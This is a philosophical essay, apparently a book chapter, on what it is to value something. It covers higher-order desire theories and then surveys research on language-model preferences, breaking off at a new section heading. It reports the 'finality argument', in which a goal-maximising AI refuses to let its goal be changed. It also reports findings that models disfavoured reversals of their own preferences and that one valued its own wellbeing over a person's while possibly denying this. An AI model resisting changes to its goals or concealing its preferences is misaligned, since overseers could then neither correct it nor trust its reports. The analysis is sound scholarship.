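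The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this unwilling addict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt explains the gap between the man's choices and his values in terms of the man's desires about his own desires. Gary Watson explains it in terms of a separate system of evaluations, and David Lewis explains it by defining valuing as desiring to desire.

### Desires about desires

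A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to lack, a first-order desire. Sider's summary of Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that produces their action, and a second-order volition as a wish for a particular desire to be their will.

Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting it to determine what you do. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but who doesn't want to take the drug. The unwilling addict, unlike the doctor, has a volition, because he wants his desire to refuse the drug to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton" addict. Both take the drug, but lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the wanton, who also has conflicting desires,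 doesn't care which of them wins.

Frankfurt was trying to define a person and free will, but we can turn his account into a condition for valuing, on which someone values refusing the drug if he wants the desire to refuse it to be his will. This condition may be too strict. A four-year-old who won't be parted from a toy rabbit seems to value it, although she has probably never had a wish about her wishes, and Frankfurt counts young children and animals as wantons. A defender could reply that she would object to losing her love for the rabbit if she understood the idea. But a volition she would have only if she understood the idea can't be what guides her now.

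Choices can reveal part of the difference between the two addicts. If someone offers the unwilling addict a free pill that removes the craving, he takes it, and his choices fit a single ordering:

no craving and no drug ≻ craving and drug ≻ craving and no drug.

This ordering is coherent, but a man with an itchy arm has one with the same structure. He would rather have no itch than scratch, and he would rather scratch than leave the itch alone, yet scratching doesn't go against his values. The two men might respond differently to further offers. The itchy man would probably accept a device that scratched his arm whenever it itched, whereas the addict might refuse a lifetime's supply of the drug even if it were free and harmless. A defender of the ordering-based account can therefore represent much of what Frankfurt describes, but she still has to judge whether the addict is rejecting the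 desire itself or some further consequence, such as his family's contempt.

To meet Frankfurt's condition, a machine would need a state about which of its own motives produced its actions. The tray machine, which looks up each pick in a table, could have extra rows for choosing between replacement tables. Its ordering would then cover its own future choices, but nothing in the machine would oppose the present table. A second controller that adjusts a thermostat's set point comes closer, because its target concerns the number that controls the boiler. A reward alone can't meet the condition, because it only changes the system from outside.

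### Where the higher desires stop

Few people would say that the thermostat with two controllers values anything, and Watson's objection to Frankfurt suggests why. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving is itself a desire. If the craving doesn't count as truly his own until a higher desire endorses it, the higher desire seems to need endorsement too. A third-order desire could endorse it, but would then need a fourth to endorse it in turn, and however many levels he has, nothing endorses the top one. He could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails.

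Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He held that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment settles all the higher levels at once. Watson replied that this just forbids further questions about those levels. In a later essay, Frankfurt compared making the commitment to deciding to stop checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer.

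Still later, Frankfurt said the series ends in satisfaction, meaning that a person has no tendency to change how he is. The tray machine has no tendency to change its table either, but Frankfurt excludes such cases by requiring the satisfaction to come from the person's understanding of his own state. This stops the regress without adding another desire, but it makes self-understanding a condition of valuing, and neither an ordering nor a second controller provides self-understanding.

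### A separate system of evaluations

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson proposes that the source of a desire matters, rather than its level. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with his beliefs about the facts, lead him to judge what is best to do. His motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. The two overlap but don't always match. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see nothing in favour of doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh.

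On this account, someone values a thing if he gives it weight when he judges what to do. The unwilling addict's craving is strong in his motivational system but has no weight in his valuational system. His evaluations are about what to do rather than about his desires, so the account doesn't need a hierarchy of higher-order desires.

One can still ask why the valuational system represents the addict's own point of view. He may have grown up thinking that idleness is shameful and now regard that as a prejudice. Watson answers that a person can disown some of his values only from the standpoint of others he keeps, so he cannot disown them all at once.

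A more damaging objection is that people don't always value what they judge best. A woman may decide that a racing car is a foolish purchase and buy it without regret. Like the addict, she acts against her judgement, but she isn't in the same position. Watson conceded in 1987 that such cases occur and that judging something good has no fixed connection with valuing it. A defender could count the thrill of driving among her values, but would then need some test other than her judgement of what is best for what belongs in the valuational system.

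To want something without valuing it, a machine would need one part that evaluates and another that moves it, and the two would have to be able to conflict. The CoinRun agent had roughly this structure, with a critic that rated positions and an actor that chose moves, but the critic had no influence once training ended. Watson, following Plato, thinks that judging something good involves some desire for it. The addict's craving overrides his judgement, but the judgement may still lead him to hide his money or phone a clinic.

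An ordering of the machine's choices can't represent the two parts separately, since it records only which option the machine chose. A set point could serve as the evaluating part if it had some influence on the boiler and something else could make the boiler act against it, though this would be very minimal evaluation. A reward might train both parts, but it would not be either of them.

### Valuing as desiring to desire

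Lewis returns to second-order desires in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He thinks valuing must be some favourable attitude, which suggests desire, but it can't be ordinary desire because of cases like the addict. The addict desires a drugged euphoria but doesn't desire to desire it, and he desires to desire an ordinary, sober state of mind. Lewis concludes that to value something is to desire to desire it.

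Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for this definition because he desires to desire the drug but doesn't value it. The natural reply is to count only the desires that someone wants to have for their own sake. The doctor wants the craving as a means to understanding his patients, and would no longer want it if he could understand them from a book.

The regress is less of a threat to Lewis than to Frankfurt, because Lewis is saying what kind of attitude valuing is and doesn't need a further desire to make that attitude the person's own. But a person can also be conflicted about what he wants to want. Suppose the addict wants to want sobriety, then comes to see this wish as left over from a harsh upbringing and would like to lose it. On Lewis's definition, he still values sobriety. One might instead say that he is giving up that value, and that whether he still holds it has no definite answer yet.

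For a machine to value something in Lewis's sense, it would have to represent its own desires, or states that play their role, and be drawn towards having some of them for their own sake. The tray machine's extra rows might show that it picks one table over another, but not that it picks that table for its own sake. A controller that adjusts a set point to save fuel fails for the same reason as the doctor. An engineer could reward a system for changing its own desires, but unless training left it wanting the new desires for their own sake, it would be changing them only for the reward.

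### A standard that came from someone else

People get their values from evolution and upbringing, so a standard can be someone's own even if it came from outside them. On Frankfurt's account, whether it is their own depends only on how their desires now fit together. He accepts the awkward consequence that if a neurosurgeon secretly gave someone a craving and a wholehearted wish to act on it, the person would act on it as freely as on any other desire.

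The AI researcher Michele Campolo describes a case, modelled on examples by the philosopher Alfred Mele, that suggests what may be missing. A boy named Alfred grows up in a cult that censors every outside idea and shapes how he reasons. He believes he is immune to common fallacies, but he is extremely closed-minded. Other people also got their values from their surroundings, but Alfred's upbringing took away his means of finding out that some of his were wrong.

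This suggests that a standard someone was given becomes his own when he can examine it and could change it for reasons he recognises. The coffee robot with an installed module for scoring routes does not meet this condition, because no part of the robot can assess whether a score is right. The same would be true if the module had formed by itself.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, sets a similar condition for what he calls full autonomy. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses how to reach a destination. Philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that decides what to aim at. Many writers on AI risk think no rational machine could do this, because of what Totschnig calls the finality argument. Suppose an agent's only final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to make paper clips. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make a million paper clips.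 If it lets someone change the goal to making staples, it expects to make ten paper clips and a million staples. It has to compare these futures by its present goal, which gives no weight to staples, so it refuses the change.

People sometimes change their final goals. For example, someone may give up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution programmed us badly, and that such a person never had a truly final goal. Totschnig thinks this explains some cases but not all, because people sometimes reorient their lives after changing their view of what makes things valuable. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's article, wonders whether projecting the right human self-image onto future AI is a meaningful aim.

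Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. An agent that learns has to keep interpreting its goal. Suppose an agent with the goal of making paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. It would have to decide whether an object with the right shape still counts as a paper clip. Specifying the goal in technical terms would only postpone the difficulty. Physicists define the metre by the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so a goal stated in metres depends on a theory of light. If that theory turned out to be confused, the agent would be like someone today ordered to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

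Totschnig argues that a generally intelligent agent would ask whether its goal was valid. It would know that a goal is valid only because of some value it serves, and it would drop a goal that served none. He argues that we should expect the agent to change its original goal whether values come from the world, from reason, from evolution or from its own will.

The argument about meaning gives a convincing reason to expect surprises, though the agent might keep the same nominal goal throughout. The argument about validity is weaker, as the unwilling addict shows. He knows that nothing justifies his craving, but it still motivates him. Similarly, a machine might understand perfectly what a justification is and go on making paper clips. Totschnig could answer that such a machine would not be fully rational, but this builds his conclusion into the definition of rationality.

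### A fixed function at the top

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision‑Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig from an engineering perspective, observing that "goal" has several meanings in AI. A utility function is a quantity to maximise, whereas in AI planning a goal is usually a condition that the system either achieves or doesn't. A planner's goal may be to have enough paper clips, and once it has them it can pursue another goal.

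She also rejects the finality argument, because it assumes the agent can predict perfectly. An agent might install an update that it wrongly expects to leave its utility function unchanged. Real systems also have limited time, so they may settle for an action that is good enough or avoid a risky one, and such a system might sometimes change its utility function deliberately. Accidental changes don't help Totschnig's case much, since an agent that alters its goal by mistake hasn't decided what to aim at.

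Dennis then considers stacking utility functions. The lower one might count paper clips, while a higher one measures the good of humanity and replaces the lower one when the world has enough paper clips. This agent wants to want paper clips only because they are useful, so it fails Lewis's condition if we count only desires that an agent wants to have for their own sake. The top function also stays fixed. Totschnig would presumably deny that the agent is fully autonomous, but Dennis thinks many lay people who saw its behaviour would probably say that it is.

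Dennis also challenges Totschnig on where values come from. On some of the theories he considers, values are facts that no agent can alter, so he has to allow that fixed values can limit a fully autonomous AI. Dennis argues that if people could impose values on an AI, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly. Much depends on how they impose them. A filter that blocks forbidden actions would constrain the machine as a locked cabinet constrains the addict, without giving the machine its own view of those actions.

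### Learning what to want in the end

If nobody can write down a good final goal, a machine might learn one. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains why this looks impossible. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen, but it will sacrifice the queen to win. It could learn the queen's worth because it had a further standard, winning. Learning differs from random change because it corrects errors, and an error is a departure from some standard. If a machine learns its final goal by correcting it against a standard, that standard was already its final goal, so Frankfurt's regress also arises in the theory of learning.

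One answer, which Petersen takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to give the machine a fixed goal that it doesn't yet understand, such as carrying out the wishes in a sealed envelope. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the note asks for tea and a 30% chance of coffee, and that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. It makes tea, which has an expected value of 0.7. If it then sees the writer throw away her teapot, it may lower the chance of tea to 20% and make coffee, with an expected value of 0.8. It still has the same final goal when it switches drinks. Bostrom says that such a machine is only learning about its goal.

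Petersen is willing to call this "learning a final value", because people seem to do the same. Ebenezer Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* first hoards money and later spreads good cheer. We could say that he learned a new final value, or that he always wanted happiness and learned what it consists of. Either way, he made a vague aim more definite.

Petersen appeals to coherence to explain how a vague aim can guide its own clarification. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines Raiffa scoring the two on research, comfort and culture, giving Harvard 7, 8 and 4 and Columbia 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Raiffa and his wife actually scored and weighted ten objectives, then lived for a week as if they had decided, to see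 how well they slept. Petersen thinks we worry about the weights because there is a further value, something like happiness, that some weights serve better than others. It may also be that no weights were right until the Raiffas settled on some.

Petersen proposes giving machines many simple goals and letting them work out an aim that fits most of those goals together. Coherence alone could lead such a machine astray, as it could the addict. The addict can remove the conflict between his craving and his values by overcoming the craving, or by deciding that the drug is fine after all. Petersen calls the second kind of adjustment "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. He argues that a person's other commitments decide between the two. If the addict also cares about his children and his work, approving of the drug would create new conflicts with those commitments. An addict with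 few other commitments might reach coherence more easily by approving of the drug.

### An agent that rewrites its evaluation

Campolo proposes building agents that don't optimise a fixed metric. The designer supplies an initial ranking of states of the world, but the agent also learns to reason, and its reasoning can change the ranking. The final ranking may be one the designer never considered.

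In Campolo's illustration, a robot starts with fixed rules for action, such as ducking when something flies at its head. Other rules give it beliefs about value, for instance that yellow is the most important colour. At first these beliefs are stored in its memory but don't affect what it does, so the robot may go on choosing red shoes. Then the designers add a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When they conflict, the mechanism makes the robot act on the belief next time and rewrites the old rule. Eventually the robot wears yellow shoes on New Year's Eve. Campolo then replaces the silly rule about yellow with beliefs that the robot reaches by reasoning it has learned.

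Before the mechanism acts, the robot resembles Watson's divided agent, except that its beliefs about value don't oppose its habits at all. Afterwards, those beliefs gradually take control of its behavior, as the addict wishes his would. The robot therefore has an internal standard of value, which can change.

A critic of the proposal asks how the agent is any freer than one that maximises a fixed utility function, apart from being harder to predict. Campolo grants that one could describe the whole process as optimising a single function, but argues that it is more useful to think of the function as changing. This reply is fair, since a function that describes the whole process is a derived objective and need not exist inside the agent. But the designers still supply the mechanism that makes the agent follow its beliefs about value. Campolo admits that the agent is therefore not completely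 free, and would be content if it behaved ethically.

### Values without a permanent goal

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a broader doubt in a LessWrong post, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI) often picture a machine with many capabilities, such as inferring what people think or finding simple explanations for what it observes, that each pursue a subgoal. A wrapper around them holds one final goal, which nothing that happens inside can alter. Nostalgebraist questions this assumption, since people seem to have values without such a wrapper, and an AGI might likewise be unsure about morality and open to persuasion.

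One commenter on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* expects real learning systems to have a spread of possible goals that depends on the situation and shifts with experience. The commenter agrees that moral uncertainty would arise by default, but doubts that a machine much cleverer than us would be open to our persuasion.

The human example is good evidence that values don't require one permanent goal, but much weaker evidence that they require no internal standard. Suppose a woman cares about honesty, loyalty and kindness, and over her life she revises her standard for each by relying on the other two. At twenty, her concern for honesty and kindness leads her to stop lying for a friend, and she comes to think loyalty requires less than she had assumed. At forty, she becomes less blunt because she cares about loyalty and kindness. At sixty, her concern for honesty and loyalty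 leads her to conclude that what she called kindness to her son was indulgence.

Each revision left some standard in place, but it doesn't follow that they all left the same one in place, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother. This also weakens Petersen's regress, which assumes that whatever corrects a goal must be more final than the goal.

Petersen might answer that the woman was seeking coherence throughout, since he suggests that coherence is the fixed goal of any agent that reasons in this way. But she could follow the same procedure throughout without aiming at it, just as a person may follow the same rules of grammar all her life without valuing them. She might also give up some coherence if keeping it required her to stop caring about her son.

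To show that values need no internal standard, we would need an example of someone who valued things without having one. The wanton addict has no standard that opposes his craving, but he doesn't seem to value refusing the drug either. A person whose goals shifted entirely with the situation would be a harder case. Suppose a man wants to drink every evening and wants to be sober when he wakes every morning, with no trace of either wish at the other time of day. We have no more reason to treat his morning regret as his real view than his evening thirst. The unwilling addict is different, because he thinks the drug is worthless even while he is taking it.

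## Language models asked which outcome they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of times which of two outcomes it thinks is better, and so collect far more choices from one model than an economist could from a shopper. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected such choices from 23 models and concluded that large language models have value systems. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote better and worse versions of some of the same outcomes and found that models' choices often did not track which versions were better.

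### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". In each prompt, they presented two of these as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. The researchers tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, from very small models up to GPT-4o.

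The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them. A program mostly selected pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had rarely appeared in earlier questions.

Mazeika and colleagues describe their data as mainly stated preferences: the model says which outcome it prefers, but its answer does not bring that outcome about. Whether models choose the same way when their choices have consequences is a separate question.

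### A utility that varies

Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a coffee mug in 16 of 20 trials. An ordinary utility function can record that the kayak ranks higher, but not that the mug sometimes wins. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. It treats each choice as if the chooser drew one utility from each outcome's curve and took the outcome with the higher draw. If outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the width of its curve, then

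P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z.

Suppose the kayak has an average of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mug has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The averages differ by 0.84, and the square root of the summed variances is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, the kayak should win about 16 times in 20. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the kayak would win with probability Φ(0.42), or about 13 times in 20.

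The researchers worked backward from the counts, adjusting an average and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted probabilities came close to the observed ones. The gaps between utilities are meaningful here because, for curves of the same width, a larger gap makes the choice more consistent. The gaps between the tray machine's cardinal utilities got their meaning from gambles instead.

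### Cycles, fit and scale

If a model chose at random, its choices would form a cycle in about a quarter of all triples of outcomes, as they do in two of the eight ways to fill in the tray machine's table. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest.

*Utility Engineering* tested the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0% of these pairs. The conference version of the paper gives a corresponding figure of 50.3% for a program that answers "A" or "B" at random. The fitted utilities are therefore much more informative than the twitching robot's 1-or-0 function, which an observer can construct only after seeing what the robot does.

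Larger models also gave more consistent answers. When asked about the same pair repeatedly, GPT-4o chose its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random program scored 58.7% rather than 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of completeness, but a chooser that is indifferent between two outcomes also has complete preferences, though its answers may be inconsistent, and a chooser with gaps in its ranking still has to pick one.

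They mostly use "scale" to mean a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fitted utilities tended to be more accurate for models with higher scores (a correlation of 0.76). These models also tended to follow the rule for expected utility with a smaller average error. For example, if $0 has a fitted utility of −1 and $100 has a fitted utility of 1, a coin flip between them should have a utility of 0. The researchers could check this by fitting a utility to the coin flip itself. This tests whether the gaps between utilities derived from inconsistent choices match the gaps derived from gambles.

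### Lives, politics and changes of preference

The researchers then used the fitted utilities to infer how models value different goods. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good. If a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives, then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers inferred roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. They also inferred that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

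Less alarmingly, larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes that would give them coercive power. Utilities also became more alike as models got larger, and their preferences on 150 American policy proposals clustered on the left. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this convergence comes from overlapping training data.

The researchers also asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. More capable models had a stronger dislike of large reversals. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

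These inferences depend on how a model interprets an "observation". Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give little weight to news of a cancer cure if it believes cancer has already been cured. They found little such distortion in practice, but they let each model assume its own starting point, so utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable.

### From a good fit to a value system

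The argument that models have value systems begins with the representation theorem that if preferences are complete and transitive, some utility function represents them. Mazeika and colleagues take a good Thurstonian fit as evidence that a model's preferences nearly meet these conditions, since random answers to so many questions would almost never fit that well. They conclude that the preferences reflect an underlying order, and they call the fitted utilities an "evaluative framework, or value system" that guides the model's actions.

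The final step combines two claims. The first is that models have values "in a decision-theoretic sense", which is close to what the ordering-based account means by preferences, and the evidence supports it fairly well for the 500 outcomes. The second is that the utilities exist inside the model and shape its decisions. A good fit rules out random answers, but it can't establish this second claim, because a model that always picked whichever description comes first in the alphabet would also produce a good fit.

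The researchers also offer evidence beyond the fit. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and compared the answers with utilities derived from forced choices. The largest models named the item with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A program that followed the alphabet would be unlikely to do this, so the ranking seems to hold across different kinds of question. The researchers also trained probes to read utilities from the models' activations, which bears more directly on the claim about the models' internals.

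Mazeika and colleagues also describe utilities as "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold". This more modest description still assumes that the agent has values. They accept that utilities do not fully account for value, partly because absolute moral prohibitions are awkward to express as numbers.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. On held-out questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers describe this as rewriting the model's utilities. But the training adjusted the probabilities of answering "A" and "B", so the objective derived from its answers would have changed even if the model had only learned to give the assembly's answers without acquiring new values. In the open-ended test, the model named the highest-utility item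 30.0% of the time after training, down from 36.6%.

### When the answer is always A

The order of the options can determine which one a model chooses. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to pick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases.

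If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins 10 of the 20 trials, so the average over both orders is a 50–50 choice. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate. Mazeika and colleagues take the improvement as strong evidence that the order effect represents indifference.

A bias towards the first option would produce the same improvement. Suppose the model adds 0.5 to the utility of whatever comes first. It would then pick the first option in both orders if $3,000 is worth 0.1 more than the car, but would always pick the money if $10,000 is worth 1 more than the car. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is using "A" to express anything.

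Three sums of money are too few to distinguish indifference from a bias or a gap in the ranking, so testing more would help. Suppose GPT-4o always answered "A" for both $2,500 and $3,500. If it also preferred $3,500 to $2,500 and its preferences were transitive, it could not be indifferent between the car and each of these sums. It might instead have something like Thornley's preferential gap, in which a small improvement to one option doesn't decide the choice.

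In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind using social science surveys of values to measure a model's "cultural alignment": that the result reflects the model rather than the test's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They conclude that current survey-based methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

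This doesn't refute the utility results, because cultural surveys differ from choices among 500 outcomes, but it shows what researchers need to check. Mazeika and colleagues tested the first assumption for their own method by repeating their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different wording, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". The fitted utilities remained strongly correlated across these versions. However, a model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact under almost any wording, so a strong correlation over hundreds of outcomes can still hide changes in close comparisons.

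In the conference version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues add a general defence against objections about order, saying that it only matters whether the utilities predict choices accurately after averaging. This is a good answer if the aim is to summarise choices among the original outcomes, but it doesn't address Khan and colleagues' second concern, which is whether answers about some cases predict answers about others.

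### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi and colleagues tested this by changing the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A, called A+, to B. Suppose it takes a decent generator over a kayak, and an excellent generator over a decent one. By transitivity, it should take the excellent generator over the kayak. If it takes the kayak, its preferences form a cycle:

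excellent generator ≻ decent generator ≻ kayak ≻ excellent generator.

The reasoning fails if the change also affects something else that matters, such as politeness in the case of Sen's dinner guest. The researchers therefore tried to vary one property at a time and to screen out unsuitable outcomes. For example, they excluded a rise in the number of followers of a particular religion, because people don't agree on whether that is better or worse.

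For each remaining outcome, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, making a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle. The researchers told it to vary quality or magnitude, such as from a poor generator to an excellent one, rather than number. People reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each ladder's order was clear and whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The second check was lenient, because the researchers kept ladders with inconclusive results. In only 9 of the 146 did all six steps clearly change just the intended property, so some apparent failures may come from flaws in the ladders.

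The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each version. The curve counts as strictly monotonic if it never falls as the versions improve.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Passes |
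| Second curve | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Fails |

In the second curve, the fourth version wins 10 of its 20 trials and the fifth wins only 9. The curve fails because of this one drop, even though every other step goes in the right direction. A curve that dropped from 20 wins to none would also fail, although it would be much stronger evidence of incoherence.

A curve can also pass without rising. Someone who would never trade a human life for a car would reject every version of the car, which is coherent. But a model that always answered "A" would also get a perfect score, whatever the outcomes were. Each version would win the ten trials out of 20 in which it was option A, so all the model's curves would be flat.

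### Reasoning helps more than size

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table gives the share that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from the smallest to the largest.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before answering improved the results at every size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But Mini did better than the full-sized model both with and without reasoning, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, though they didn't test this explanation.

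Results from other companies' models were also mixed. Llama-3.1-8B passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, with reasoning on. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

When asked to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models chose the one ranked higher on the ladder 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4% of the time, yet more than 40% of its curves fell at some point. Its choices didn't consistently reflect the improvements when it compared the outcome with something else.

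Other measures show that the failures usually occurred within a rising trend. Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the observed one that moves in only one direction. Its R², the share of the variation this curve accounts for, averaged 0.93. But the fitted curve can also fall throughout, so a high R² doesn't by itself show that a model preferred the better versions. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for a rising trend in the individual trials, found one in 77.2% of cases.

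In the third test, a regression predicted choices in held-back pairs from the version's place on the ladder and the identity of the fixed statement. The researchers scored it by AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a randomly selected trial in which the ladder's outcome won above one in which it lost. The average AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 after they shuffled the places on the ladder. The improvements therefore affected the models' choices, even where some steps went wrong.

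These measures also make the benefit of reasoning less clear. For all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning reduced the share of cases with a significant rising trend, so some of the gain in strict monotonicity may come from curves that became flat. For Mini, reasoning raised the AUC by 0.021, but it raised the AUC with shuffled ladders by 0.030. This suggests its choices became more predictable mainly because of the fixed statements rather than because it followed the ladders more closely. Opus 4.6's curves were also notably flat, which may help explain its high score.

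The weakest categories were religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, and argue that noise alone would have affected all categories equally. But only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom. Noise also has more effect when two outcomes are close in value, so a coherent but noisy model could do worse in some categories than in others.

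### Old outcomes and altered ones

The two sets of headline figures are closer than they look. If each of the six steps on a ladder went the right way 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 74% of curves (0.95⁶) would pass. On the same assumption, a pass rate of 58.6% corresponds to about 91% per step. A model's utility function can therefore predict most single choices correctly while the model still fails many tests that require six correct steps in a row.

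Even a chooser that exactly followed the Thurstonian model would sometimes fail. Suppose its true chance of choosing the outcome is 0.5 for one version and 0.6 for the next. In 20 independent trials of each, the better version would win fewer times about once in five. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model selects its words, to 0. Mazeika and colleagues had used 1. But at 0, ten repetitions with the options in the same order tend to give the same answer, so 20 trials may contain little more information than one trial in each order. A fall from 20 wins to 10 may mean only that the model's choice has begun to depend on the order.

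The tests still differ. The fitted utility function assigns a number to each of the 500 outcomes, which appeared in an average of about 36 comparisons each. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on new pairs of outcomes that already had numbers. It has no number for a newly rewritten outcome so, like the tray machine's table, it does not predict what the chooser will do when a new item appears.

A model's choices can therefore be free of cycles and still become inconsistent when an option is altered. Suppose a model prefers a decent generator to a kayak, a kayak to a mug, and a decent generator to a mug. These choices contain no cycle. If the model also prefers an excellent generator to a decent one, but picks the kayak over the excellent generator, the larger set does contain a cycle. A test that samples random triples from 500 varied outcomes can easily miss this, because the triples will seldom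 include two versions of the same thing.

The results on scale may also be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues compared models whose exam scores differed greatly, whereas most of Ajayi and colleagues' evidence on size comes from three versions of one recent model. Coherence could rise as models go from very weak to fairly capable and then depend more on how developers train them.

On the ordering-based account, the utility results are good evidence that the largest models have preferences over the outcomes in the set, at least where the order of the options doesn't decide the answer. The ladder results matter more if preferences are dispositions to choose, because a disposition should cover cases nobody has presented yet. They suggest the models' dispositions only partly form a ranking. They also show that choices shift as an outcome improves, which is the kind of responsiveness Guala looks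 for in mice and crabs.

Neither set of choices can establish the goal-based account. If one internal standard graded every outcome and always decided the choice, an excellent generator should beat whatever a decent one beats. The reversals therefore count against such a standard, if the ladders are sound. But the model might still use different standards for different comparisons, or apply one standard unreliably. Passing every ladder would be better evidence of an internal standard than avoiding cycles, because the model would have to respond correctly to improvements it hadn't seen before. A long enough lookup table could also pass, though, so researchers would still have to look inside the model.

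## Language models that must do the task they choose

When a language model says it would rather receive a kayak than a coffee mug, it receives neither, so its choice has no consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each model choose between two tasks and then do the one it chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, which is the dispositional reading that economists apply to shoppers.

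### Sorting words, answering strangers, starting a job

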